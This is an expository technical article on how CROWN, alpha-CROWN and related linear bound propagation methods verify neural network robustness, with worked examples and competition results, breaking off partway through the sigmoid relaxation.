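# Linear bound propagation for neural network verification: how CROWN and alpha-CROWN handle max and other non-linear operations

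## What a verifier has to prove, and why it uses bounds

Neural network verification means proving that a trained neural network behaves correctly on every input in a given set. Linear bound propagation, one of the main techniques, replaces each non-linear operation in the network with two linear functions, one that never exceeds the operation and one that never falls below it, and combines these functions into a guaranteed limit on the network's output. CROWN and alpha-CROWN are two widely used algorithms of this kind. Both handle operations on a single number well, but they handle the maximum of several numbers, which many image-recognition networks compute in their pooling layers, less well.

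A slight change to an image can turn it into an adversarial input, one that a neural network classifier assigns to the wrong class. Testing can find adversarial inputs, but ruling them out requires a proof, because even a small neighbourhood of an image contains far more inputs than anyone could try.

### The verification question

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, state the problem as the search for a minimum. Let f be a network with a single output, and let C be the input region, the set of inputs for which the property must hold. For an image x₀ the input region is usually the box of all images whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most some small number ε. The property is that f(x) > 0 for every x in C, which amounts to

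min f(x) over all x in C > 0.

A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. To put it in this form, we subtract another class's score from the true class's score. This margin is a linear function of the scores, so a final linear layer with one output can compute it. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the classifier picks the true class throughout C if all nine stay positive.

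Verifiers also check properties other than the robustness of image classifiers. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test case, issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and the properties concern the advice a network gives over whole ranges of these values. Some tools search for violations of a property. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) specifies the undesired behaviour and checks whether any permitted input produces it. Such an input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

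The networks consist of a few simple kinds of layer. In a fully connected layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer plus a constant, v = b + w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ. A convolution layer also computes weighted sums, but each neuron uses only a few neighbouring values, and all neurons in the layer share one small set of weights. Both operations are linear in this field's usual loose sense, which allows the added constant.

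The non-linear layers make verification difficult. The most common one applies ReLU(u) = max(0, u) to each value separately, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A max-pooling layer divides its input into small groups, usually without overlap, and outputs the largest value in each group. A node that outputs the largest of its inputs is called a max node. ReLU is a very simple max node with two inputs, one of which is always 0.

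Verifiers for general networks represent the function they check as a computation graph. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are inputs, constants or elementary operations, and whose edges carry the result of one operation to the next. Its toy example, f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, has four operation nodes: multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply ReLU, and add 3. Residual networks, transformers, and controllers joined to a model of the machine they steer can all be represented this way. A verifier that can bound each elementary operation can therefore bound any graph that combines them.

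### Why an exact answer is expensive

Each ReLU has two linear pieces, the constant 0 for negative inputs and the identity for positive ones, and a max node with k inputs has k pieces. Fixing the piece for every ReLU and max node makes the whole network linear, and a routine linear program can then find its minimum over the part of a box where those pieces apply. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of pieces. The ACAS Xu networks are very small by current standards, with 300 neurons each, and still allow up to 2³⁰⁰. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) recall in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original proof attempts on these networks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

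Many combinations are impossible in any given case, and a good algorithm can skip them, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. As Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz point out, verification is NP-complete even for simple networks and properties. This is because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. One of the 2026 competition's benchmarks encodes 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a formula, where a clause is satisfied if at least one of its three alternatives is true. A single ReLU can test a clause. If a, b and c represent the three alternatives, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when all three are false and 0 otherwise.

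Fractional inputs would wrongly pass this test, since a = b = c = 1/3 also gives 0. Half of each benchmark network's structure therefore detects inputs other than 0 and 1. Some permitted input then produces the target output exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that could quickly decide whether such an input exists for every such network could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

A complete verifier, given enough time, proves or refutes every property. An incomplete verifier quickly computes a lower bound on the minimum of f over the input region. If the bound is above 0, so is the minimum, and the property holds. If the bound is 0 or less, the verifier must return "unknown". For example, if the true minimum is 0.2 and the computed bound is −0.1, the property is true, but the bound is too loose to prove it. Almost all research on linear relaxations, including those for max, aims to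 tighten the bound without making it much slower to compute.

Complete and incomplete verifiers must both be sound, which means that they never certify a false property. An incomplete verifier can be sound because it may answer "unknown" when it can't decide. SobolBox, one of the 2026 competition entrants, is not sound. It evaluates the network at many sampled points, searches from there for extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if the extremes it found exclude a violation. The true extremes may lie further out, so the tool's developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Even a sound method can fail in practice because of a programming error or rounding. Many of the soundness proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers work with finite precision.

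In practice, incomplete and complete verifiers work together. Li and colleagues describe the usual order for control problems. A falsifier first searches for a counterexample by following gradients. If it finds none, an incomplete verifier tries to prove the property in one pass. Only if that also fails does a complete verifier use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. A tighter bound lets the incomplete verifier prove more properties and leaves the complete verifier fewer cases to split.

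### From intervals to linear bounds

The simplest way to compute a bound is interval arithmetic. It gives each quantity in the network a lower and an upper limit, then uses rules to carry these limits through each operation. For sums, [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. For differences, [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], because the difference is smallest when the first number is smallest and the second is largest.

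If x is between 0 and 1, then 2x lies in [0, 2] and 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1]. ReLU maps this interval to [0, 1], so ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 lies in [3, 4]. These bounds are exact because the function equals 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1.

It is exact because x occurs only once. Over the same range, x − x is always 0, but the rule for differences gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The lower limit −1 would require the first x to be 0 while the second is 1. Interval arithmetic allows this because it keeps only the range of each quantity, not their shared dependence on the same input.

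This happens constantly in a neural network because the neurons of a layer usually depend on many of the same inputs. Ostrovsky and colleagues give a small example in which the output is 0 for every input x between −1 and 1. When they cut one hidden neuron off from x and kept only its range, the output could reach 2. A verifier using the cut-down network would find counterexamples that no real input produces. In a deep network, this looseness can build up from layer to layer.

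Linear bounds recover much of the precision that interval bounds lose. They bound each quantity below and above with linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. The coefficients of these functions preserve the dependence on the input, so terms can cancel. For example, x − x becomes (1 − 1)x, which is 0.

ReLU is not linear, so the method needs a linear relaxation, a linear lower and a linear upper function that enclose ReLU over the range of its input. Consider y = ReLU(x) − x for x between −1 and 1. Its true values run from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic puts ReLU(x) in [0, 1] and −x in [−1, 1], and hence y in [−1, 2]. On the same range ReLU satisfies

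x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2.

Subtracting x throughout gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 1/2 − x/2. The upper bound is largest at x = −1, where it equals 1, so the linear bounds give the exact range [0, 1].

The result depends on which lines the verifier picks. The constant 0 is also a valid lower bound for ReLU, but using it gives only y ≥ −x, which can be as low as −1. That is no better than the interval result and would not prove, for instance, that y is always above −0.5. alpha-CROWN was designed largely to choose these lines well. A max node allows even more options, because the lines become planes in several variables.

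For a whole network, the result is a linear function a·x + b that lies below f everywhere in the input region. Setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper limit directly gives the function's minimum over a box. CROWN computes a and b in a backward pass, starting at the output and substituting relaxations until only the input is left. Li and colleagues say this procedure gives tighter bounds than plain interval propagation because it preserves linear dependencies.

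### How to measure a verifier

One of two measures common in experiments on these methods is the certified radius of an input, which is the largest perturbation size ε for which the verifier proves that the classification does not change. Binary search approximates it by repeating the proof at different sizes, each time halving the gap between a size that worked and one that failed. The certified radius never exceeds the distance to the nearest adversarial input, and it is usually smaller because the bounds are loose. When two sound verifiers are run on the same network and input, the one with the larger certified radius has the tighter bounds.

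The other measure is the share of test inputs that the verifier certifies at a fixed ε. It is called certified accuracy when only correctly classified inputs are counted. Ladner and colleagues report such figures for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using alpha-beta-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At ε = 2/255, about two brightness levels per pixel, a convolutional network called CNN-7 classified 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly, and the verifier certified 66.04%. At ε = 8/255, a CNN-7 trained for that larger ε classified 57.19% correctly, and the verifier certified 35.49%.

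Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. A wider version of CNN-7 had a lower certified accuracy than the narrower network, 60.28% at ε = 2/255, but the verifier also ran out of time on more of its images (14.33%, against 6.58%). If all the undecided images were safe, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%, so the experiment doesn't show which is more robust.

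### The tools

CROWN appeared in 2018 and DeepPoly, a closely related method, in 2019. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of another tool describe both as methods that propagate a single lower and a single upper bound. alpha-CROWN followed in 2020 and uses gradient ascent to choose the slopes of the lower lines. In 2021, beta-CROWN made it possible to include the case distinctions of branch and bound in bound propagation without a linear-programming solver.

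The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines these methods with later ones. Its developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report in *Clip-and-Verify* that it won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025, and Ladner and colleagues place it first again in both tracks of the 2026 contest. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points. alpha-beta-CROWN scored 2344.0 of a possible 2400 points in the regular track and all 600 in the extended one. Vibecheck, which came second with 2278.6 and 574.0, also optimises the slopes of its ReLU relaxations in the style of alpha-CROWN.

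The 2026 competition also included a baseline called SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then runs CROWN and alpha-CROWN without branch and bound. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, compared with 1,982 for alpha-beta-CROWN. Part of that gap comes from other differences, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and entered 17 benchmarks, while alpha-beta-CROWN entered 24.

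## How CROWN passes linear bounds backwards through a network

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN for fully connected networks with any activation function that can be bounded by one line above and one below. CROWN's backward pass replaces one layer at a time with expressions in terms of the layer before it.

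### The steps of the backward pass

At every stage the verifier holds a row of coefficients a and a constant d such that

f(x) ≥ a·v + d for every x in the input region,

where v is the vector of values at the layer the pass has reached. At the output, v is f(x) itself, so the pass starts with a = 1 and d = 0. For a classifier, f should be the margin between two classes. Zhang and colleagues first state their test with separate bounds on the two scores, then note that a pass on the difference gives a better result.

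At an affine layer, v = Wu + b, where u holds the values one layer further back. Substitution gives

a·v + d = (aW)·u + (a·b + d).

The new coefficients are aW, and the constant grows by a·b. Nothing is lost here, because the two sides are equal.

At a non-linear layer, each value is vᵢ = σ(zᵢ) for some activation function σ. The pass needs intermediate bounds, a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each zᵢ, and two lines that enclose σ between them:

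s·z + t ≤ σ(z) ≤ S·z + T for l ≤ z ≤ u.

It then needs a linear function below aᵢσ(zᵢ). If aᵢ is positive, multiplying the lower line by aᵢ provides one. If aᵢ is negative, multiplication reverses the inequality, so the upper line is the right choice:

aᵢσ(zᵢ) ≥ aᵢ(s·zᵢ + t) if aᵢ ≥ 0,

aᵢσ(zᵢ) ≥ aᵢ(S·zᵢ + T) if aᵢ < 0.

This is the sign rule. The chosen slope multiplies the coefficient, and the chosen intercept, times aᵢ, goes into the constant d. For an upper bound on the output, the two choices swap. (One slide in Zhang (2021), in *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, prints the rule for lower bounds the wrong way round. The theorem in the 2018 paper has it right.)

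For a network with three weight matrices, the final coefficients are

a = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that hold the chosen slopes. The signs in W₃ determine the slopes in D₂, and the signs in W₃D₂W₂ determine those in D₁. The verifier therefore can't choose a neuron's line until it knows how everything between that neuron and the output uses its value, which is why the pass runs backwards. The same neuron may need its lower line for one output and its upper line for another.

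The last step, concretization, turns the linear function into a number by taking its minimum over the input region. For a norm ball, the set of all x with ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε, the minimum has a closed form:

min (a·x + d) = a·x₀ + d − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The last term is the most that a step of size ε can lower a·x. If each coordinate can move by up to ε independently, p is infinite, q = 1, and the term is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For a Euclidean ball, p = q = 2 and the term is ε times the Euclidean length of a. For p = 1, the absolute changes to the coordinates can sum to at most ε, and the term is ε times the largest absolute coefficient.

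Other input regions work too, as long as the verifier can minimise a linear function over them. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) covers sentences in which an adversary may replace a limited number of words with synonyms. It uses a dynamic program that goes through the sentence word by word and records the lowest value of the bound for each number of replacements so far.

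### The two lines for a ReLU

If l ≥ 0, a ReLU passes its input on unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. In both cases one line describes it exactly. The remaining case, l < 0 < u, is an unstable ReLU. Its upper line runs through the points (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

No other line above the ReLU on this range lies lower at any point. For the lower line, there is a choice:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any α between 0 and 1.

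This holds because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is linear in α, so its minimum is always at α = 0 or α = 1. Fast-Lin, an earlier method for ReLU networks, uses α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. Zhang and colleagues show that Fast-Lin is a special case of CROWN. Both methods calculate α from a fixed formula, whereas alpha-CROWN searches for a good value.

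### A network worked by hand

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 0.5), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

The true minimum of y is 0. The argument of h₁ is always larger than that of h₂, so h₁ is never below h₂, and both are 0 when x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.5.

Interval arithmetic puts h₁ in [0, 2.5] and h₂ in [0, 2], and concludes that y ≥ 0 − 2 = −2. CROWN first needs the lines for the two ReLUs, both of which are unstable:

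| Node | l | u | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −1.5 | 2.5 | x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 | 0.625(x₁ + x₂) + 1.25 |
| h₂ | −2 | 2 | x₁ + x₂ | 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 |

The coefficient of h₁ in y is +1 and that of h₂ is −1. By the sign rule, a lower bound on y uses the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 0.5) − (0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1) = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5.

Over the box, this function is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where it equals −1.5. The dual-norm formula gives the same value, −0.5 − 1, because the centre is 0, ε is 1, and the absolute coefficients add up to 1. If the inputs came from the unit disc instead, the same lines would still be valid and would give −0.5 − 0.71 = −1.21.

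The lost 1.5 comes entirely from the lower line of h₁. At the corner x₁ = x₂ = −1, both ReLUs output 0. The upper line of h₂ also gives 0 there, so it adds no error, but the lower line of h₁ gives −1.5, even though a ReLU is never negative.

Setting α = 0 for h₁ would remove the error at that corner, but the bound would become y ≥ −0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 1, which falls to −2 at the opposite corner, no better than the interval result. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.625 leaves a smaller error at each end and gives a lower bound of about −0.94, so the older rule is tighter than CROWN's on this network.

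The upper bound on y uses the lower line of h₂, and the slope of that line depends on how the rule handles ties, because the two limits for h₂ are equally far from 0. Under the rule in the CROWN paper, a tie gives slope 1, so y ≤ 2. Xu and colleagues write the rule with a strict inequality, u > |l|, so a tie gives slope 0 and y ≤ 2.5. Both bounds are sound, and the true maximum is 0.5.

### How well the default slopes do

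Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN's rule gave clearly larger certified radii than Fast-Lin's on bigger networks. They tested 100 random images from the test set, excluding misclassified ones, and chose the class to defend against at random. On a four-layer network for MNIST (handwritten digits) with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified radius for changes to every pixel rose 21%, from 0.00823 to 0.00997. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it rose 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin in these experiments.

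An average gain doesn't rule out losses in particular cases, and CROWN can even do worse than interval arithmetic. A small network that Xu and colleagues use as an example shows how. Its inputs satisfy −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3, and it has two hidden layers:

g₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), g₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂),

k₁ = ReLU(4g₁ − 2g₂), k₂ = ReLU(2g₁ + g₂),

y = −2k₁ + k₂.

The argument of k₁ lies between −36 and 28, so k₁ is unstable. Its coefficient is negative, which calls for the upper line, 0.4375z + 15.75. The argument of k₂ is never negative, so k₂ simply equals 2g₁ + g₂. Substituting both gives

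y ≥ −1.5g₁ + 2.75g₂ − 31.5.

Now g₁ has a negative coefficient, so we use its upper line, and we use the lower line for g₂. Xu and colleagues give that lower line slope 0 in this example, which yields y ≥ −42. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −56, and the true minimum is −33, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.5. But the argument of g₂ ranges from −10 to 18, so CROWN's area rule would set the slope to 1. With the same intermediate bounds, the lower bound would then be −66.

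Xu and colleagues note that using slope 0 for every unstable ReLU makes the relaxation provably tighter than intervals. The area rule has no such guarantee, which matters in practice for networks trained to have tight interval bounds. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained one such network, a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST, and verified it at ε = 0.3. Interval arithmetic failed to certify 10.68% of the test images, and CROWN failed on 65.26%. Such networks are unusual. In a demonstration supplied with auto_LiRPA, Xu and colleagues' library, intervals usually give very loose bounds on a network trained only to resist attacks. Since both methods are sound, a verifier can run both and keep the tighter bound.

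### Finding the intermediate bounds

The lines for a ReLU depend on l and u, so the verifier must find these limits before the final pass. In the first hidden layer, each argument is a linear function of the input, so concretization gives its exact range. For a neuron in a later layer, the verifier treats the neuron's argument as the network's output and runs a backward pass from there. That pass needs the limits of all earlier layers, so the verifier works through the layers from front to back, although each pass runs from back to front. Li and colleagues call this recursive method the simplest and tightest way to obtain the limits.

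This step also takes the most computation. A verifier can handle a whole layer at once by giving each neuron its own row in a matrix of coefficients. With n neurons per layer, multiplying this matrix by a weight matrix takes about n³ operations, and layer k needs about k such multiplications. For m layers, the total is of order m²n³, as the CROWN paper states, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the work. The limits also depend on ε, so a binary search for the certified radius must recompute them at every step. Even so, the 2018 implementation took about a minute on one processor core to compute a certified radius for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

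Once the limits are known, a pass from a single output takes about as much computation as backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients. Zhang describes CROWN as a "generalized" gradient. If the input region shrinks to one point, the chosen slopes become the actual slopes of the activation functions, and the final coefficients are the gradient at that point. His slides list typical running times of seconds for bound propagation, minutes for linear programming and hours for exact mixed-integer programming. The faster methods usually give looser bounds.

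Some methods find the limits with less computation. One uses interval arithmetic for all hidden layers and runs a single backward pass from the output. Another, the forward mode, writes every neuron's bounds as linear functions of the input and computes them layer by layer towards the output. The computation it needs grows with the number of inputs, which is 3,072 for a small colour image, whereas the computation for the final backward pass grows with the number of outputs, often ten.

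The forward mode is also less precise, because it bounds the neurons of a layer separately before the next layer combines them. In the network with outputs k₁ and k₂, it bounds the two neurons before their dependence on g₁ can cancel, so it gives a bound of −56, the same as interval arithmetic. The backward pass avoids this by adding up the coefficients of g₁ before it computes a bound.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on a transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences and reached 82.0% accuracy with normal training. When an adversary could replace one word, interval arithmetic verified 0.6% of the test sentences and the forward mode verified 60.6%. Using the forward mode for the hidden limits and a backward pass for the output raised this to 65.0%. With six replacements, the figures were 0.6%, 35.0% and 38.7%. On a normally trained LSTM, an older type of language network,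 none of these methods verified more than 0.6%, so their ranking is a poor guide to whether any of them will succeed on a given architecture.

### From layers to computation graphs

The original algorithm assumes that each layer feeds only the next, which isn't true of many networks. In a residual network, for example, a value can skip several layers and rejoin the computation later. Before the auto_LiRPA library, researchers derived and programmed a new version of the method for each architecture. The library applies the backward pass to any computation graph.

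Each node in the graph stores the coefficients that multiply its value in the current bound on the output. At the start, the output node has coefficient 1 and all others have 0. When the algorithm processes a node, it replaces that node's value with a linear expression in the node's inputs, adds the resulting coefficients to those the inputs already hold, and resets the node's own coefficient to 0. A node enters the processing queue only after the algorithm has processed every node that uses its value and affects the output. Xu and colleagues prove that only the input nodes have non-zero coefficients at the end and that the resulting linear bounds are sound.

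Waiting for all of a node's coefficients before continuing backwards matters when several paths meet at that node. Suppose the graph for y = h₁ − h₂ computes x₁ + x₂ once and sends the result to both ReLUs. The sum then receives a coefficient of 1 from h₁ and −0.5 from h₂, for a total of 0.5. Bounding the two contributions separately would give −1.5 − 2 = −3.5 instead of −1.5. If the shared node were non-linear, waiting would also affect which bounding functions the sign rule selects, because the total of 0.5 is positive and so needs only the node's lower function.

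With this scheme, the graph algorithm never has to know what a node computes. Each type of node supplies two things. Its interval rule turns ranges of the inputs into a range of the output, and its linear relaxation gives a lower and an upper linear function over those ranges. For an affine node the two functions coincide. For a node with two inputs p and q, they have the form

s₁p + s₂q + t ≤ π(p, q) ≤ S₁p + S₂q + T,

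and the sign rule selects one side as a whole. To add an operation, a programmer follows the steps in auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators*, one of which is to write a class with its propagation rules. The base class in auto_LiRPA has separate methods for intervals, forward linear bounds and backward linear bounds.

A max node fits this interface. Its interval rule sets the output's lower limit to the largest of the inputs' lower limits, and the upper limit to the largest of their upper limits. Choosing the two linear functions is harder.

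### DeepPoly and current implementations

DeepPoly performs essentially the same computation as CROWN's backward pass. Its back-substitution replaces each neuron with a linear bound in terms of earlier neurons until only inputs remain. The auto_LiRPA documentation lists the method as "CROWN/DeepPoly", and LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, call the two analyses equivalent. The equivalence applies to the propagation, but a tool's results also depend on which relaxation it uses for each operation, and DeepPoly has its own rule for max.

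auto_LiRPA runs in Python and computes the bounds for alpha-beta-CROWN. Luna is a newer implementation in C++, intended for verifiers written in other languages. It first runs interval arithmetic through the whole graph to find out which ReLUs are unstable. It then runs backward passes to tighten the limits of the unstable ones and finishes with a pass from the output. Stable ReLUs keep their interval limits, since their relaxation is already exact. Luna also skips the extra passes for a first linear layer, where intervals over a box are exact.

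Where paths meet, Luna uses the same kind of counter as auto_LiRPA to delay processing a node until all its dependents have been processed. When a node has several inputs, Luna passes the accumulated constant to only one of them so that it isn't counted several times when the paths merge again. Luna's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to rounding errors.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna and auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from the 2025 verification competition. Both libraries ran alpha-CROWN with 20 optimisation steps and a limit of 300 seconds per instance. On CPUs, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 instances and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. On a GPU, both finished every instance, and Luna was roughly two to three times as fast. The average widths of the computed output ranges were mostly within a few per cent of each other, as one would expect from two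 implementations of the same algorithm. The largest gap was on a benchmark of controller approximations, where Luna's ranges were about 10% narrower.

The two libraries differ more in the operations they support. Li and colleagues list max and min among the operations that alpha-beta-CROWN supports, along with a version of max that reduces an array to its largest value. Luna's published list includes linear and convolution layers, batch normalisation, ReLU, sigmoid, addition, subtraction and several operations that rearrange data, but not max.

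## Optimized slopes, curved functions and products

CROWN sets the lower slope α of each unstable ReLU from that neuron's input bounds alone, without considering how the rest of the network uses its output. alpha-CROWN optimizes all the slopes together to make the final bound as tight as possible. Curved activation functions and products also have many valid relaxations, and a verifier can optimize the choice among them in a similar way.

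### Choosing slopes by gradient ascent

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat these slopes as free parameters. Since every α between 0 and 1 is sound, so is any combination of slopes in a network with 1,000 unstable ReLUs, and the verifier can search for the best one:

max over α of ( min over x in C of L(x, α) ), with every α in [0, 1].

Here L(x, α) is the linear function that the backward pass produces. (The paper prints a minimum over α by mistake. LeCates and Wu give the formula correctly.)

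Concretization solves the inner minimum in closed form, so the verifier only has to optimize the slopes, which it does by projected gradient ascent. In each round, it runs the backward pass with the current slopes and computes the derivative of the bound with respect to each slope. It then moves every slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope that has left [0, 1] to the nearer end. The bound is sound after every round, so the verifier can stop early and accept a looser bound.

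The small network y = h₁ − h₂ shows what there is to gain. With s = x₁ + x₂, which ranges from −2 to 2, the two neurons are h₁ = ReLU(s + 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(s). With a free slope α in the lower line of h₁, the lower bound becomes

y ≥ α(s + 0.5) − (0.5s + 1) = (α − 0.5)s + 0.5α − 1.

If α is below 0.5, the coefficient of s is negative and the minimum lies at s = 2. If α is above 0.5, the minimum lies at s = −2. The bound is therefore

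2(α − 0.5) + 0.5α − 1 = 2.5α − 2 for α ≤ 0.5,

−2(α − 0.5) + 0.5α − 1 = −1.5α for α ≥ 0.5.

The lower bound rises until α = 0.5 and then falls, so its best value is −0.75. This is half as far from the true minimum of 0 as CROWN's default bound of −1.5.

Gradient ascent from CROWN's slope of 1 with a step size of 0.1 moves α to 0.85, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.4. The bound improves to −1.275, −1.05 and −0.825, then drops to −1 because the last step overshot the maximum. Implementations therefore shrink the step size over the iterations, and it makes sense to keep the best bound found.

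A slope that suits one bound may not suit another. Suppose the network had h₁ as a second output. The lower bound on h₁ alone is −1.5α, which is best at α = 0, while y needs α = 0.5. The upper bound on y depends instead on the lower slope of h₂, here called β:

y ≤ (0.625s + 1.25) − βs.

At β = 0.625 the terms in s cancel and y ≤ 1.25, compared with y ≤ 2 under CROWN's rule. Each backward pass is a separate proof, so two passes can use different lines for the same neuron. Luna therefore keeps separate slopes for each node where a backward pass starts, and optimises the lower and upper output bounds in separate runs. LeCates and Wu note that using the same slopes for both often gives less precise bounds, although separate runs take more computation.

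### Comparison with linear programming

Before alpha-CROWN, verifiers usually computed tighter bounds than CROWN's by solving a linear program. The program treats the output h of each unstable ReLU as a variable, and the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line confine (z, h) to a triangle. Bound propagation allows only one lower line per neuron, which seems like a disadvantage.

With the best slopes, bound propagation loses this disadvantage and gives the same answer as the linear program, provided both methods use the same intermediate bounds. The line αz is a weighted average of the two lower constraints, with weight α on z and 1 − α on 0. In linear programming, the weights used to combine constraints into a lower bound are called dual variables, and the best weights give a bound equal to the program's minimum. The match between the two methods follows from a 2019 result by Salman and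 colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, that the slopes correspond to these dual variables.

In the small network, the program minimises max(0, s + 0.5) − 0.5s − 1. The minimum is −0.75, at s = −0.5, and it matches the optimised bound. The true value of h₂ at that point is 0, but its upper line allows 0.75. No choice of α can remove this error, because the upper line has no free slope.

alpha-CROWN can even beat the linear program when the program's intermediate bounds stay fixed. Add another neuron k = ReLU(y) and let the output be −k. CROWN's default slopes put y between −1.5 and 2, which gives the upper line

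k ≤ (2/3.5)(y + 1.5).

With these limits fixed, the largest y that the triangles allow is 1.25, so the linear program gives k ≤ 1.57 and an output of at least −1.57. Optimised slopes put y between −0.75 and 1.25, which lowers the upper line to

k ≤ (1.25/2)(y + 0.75).

Now k ≤ 1.25, and the output is at least −1.25. The true minimum is −0.5. The slopes improved the result by narrowing the range over which the last ReLU needs a relaxation. A linear program can't do this in a single solve, because the constraints would multiply variables by each other and no longer be linear.

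Xu and colleagues plot this effect on an example. The linear program built on CROWN's default limits gave a much tighter bound than CROWN itself, but alpha-CROWN overtook it early in a run of 200 steps. A new linear program with the optimised limits was slightly tighter again. This last gap is expected because gradient ascent doesn't always find the best slopes. According to the paper, though, gradient ascent can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving the linear program.

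The paper also measured how optimised slopes affect verification time in branch and bound, using properties of CIFAR-10 networks. On the easiest set, a verifier that solved linear programs took an average of 522 seconds per property. One that used unoptimised bounds and processed many cases at once on a graphics processor took 587 seconds, so parallel processing alone did not make up for the loose bounds. Optimised slopes cut the time to 94 seconds without batching and 12 seconds with it. On a deeper network, the four times were 2,855, 2,999, 287 and 82 seconds, in the same order.

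LeCates and Wu describe a problem with optimising the intermediate bounds. Luna's objective contains only the output bounds, so an update can loosen an intermediate bound if that temporarily improves the output bound, and the looser bound may make more ReLUs unstable. Luna therefore keeps the tightest intermediate bound found so far and uses it whenever the new one is worse. It still computes the gradient as if it had used the new bound, because otherwise the slopes that produced that bound would receive a gradient of zero and might never recover.

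Optimising the slopes takes more computation than CROWN because T optimisation steps require T full backward passes (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*). Xu and colleagues used 100 steps for the first bound and at most 10 for each case in branch and bound.

Le and colleagues extended the optimisation to PReLU, an activation that multiplies negative inputs by a learned factor a instead of setting them to 0. If a is between 0 and 1, the upper line runs from (l, al) to (u, u), and any slope between a and 1 gives a sound lower line through the origin. Setting a = 0 gives the ordinary ReLU bounds. They needed the extension to verify decoders that reconstruct images from radio signals, because replacing PReLU with ReLU would have reduced image quality by about 2 decibels.

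### Chords and tangents for sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The tanh function has the same shape but rises from −1 to 1. Both are convex (curve upwards) for negative inputs and concave (curve downwards) for positive ones.

If the whole range [l, u] is negative, the chord joining the curve's two endpoints lies above the curve, and any tangent lies below it. If the whole range is positive, the chord lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. The chord is fixed, but the tangent can touch the curve at any point in the range. Choosing this point is like choosing α for ReLU, because every choice is sound and gradient ascent can search for the best one.

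When the range contains 0, the chord is not always an upper bound. It lies above the curve only if it is no steeper than the curve at the upper endpoint u. For a sigmoid on [−2, 2], the chord's slope is 0.19, while the curve's slope at 2 is only 0.105, so the chord is not an upper bound. At z = 1, for example, the chord has height 0.69 and the curve has height 0.73.

The upper line must then be a tangent that touches the curve on its concave side and stays above it at l. The leftmost permitted point of contact, d, is where the tangent passes exactly through the left endpoint:

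σ′(d)(d − l) = σ(d) − σ(l).

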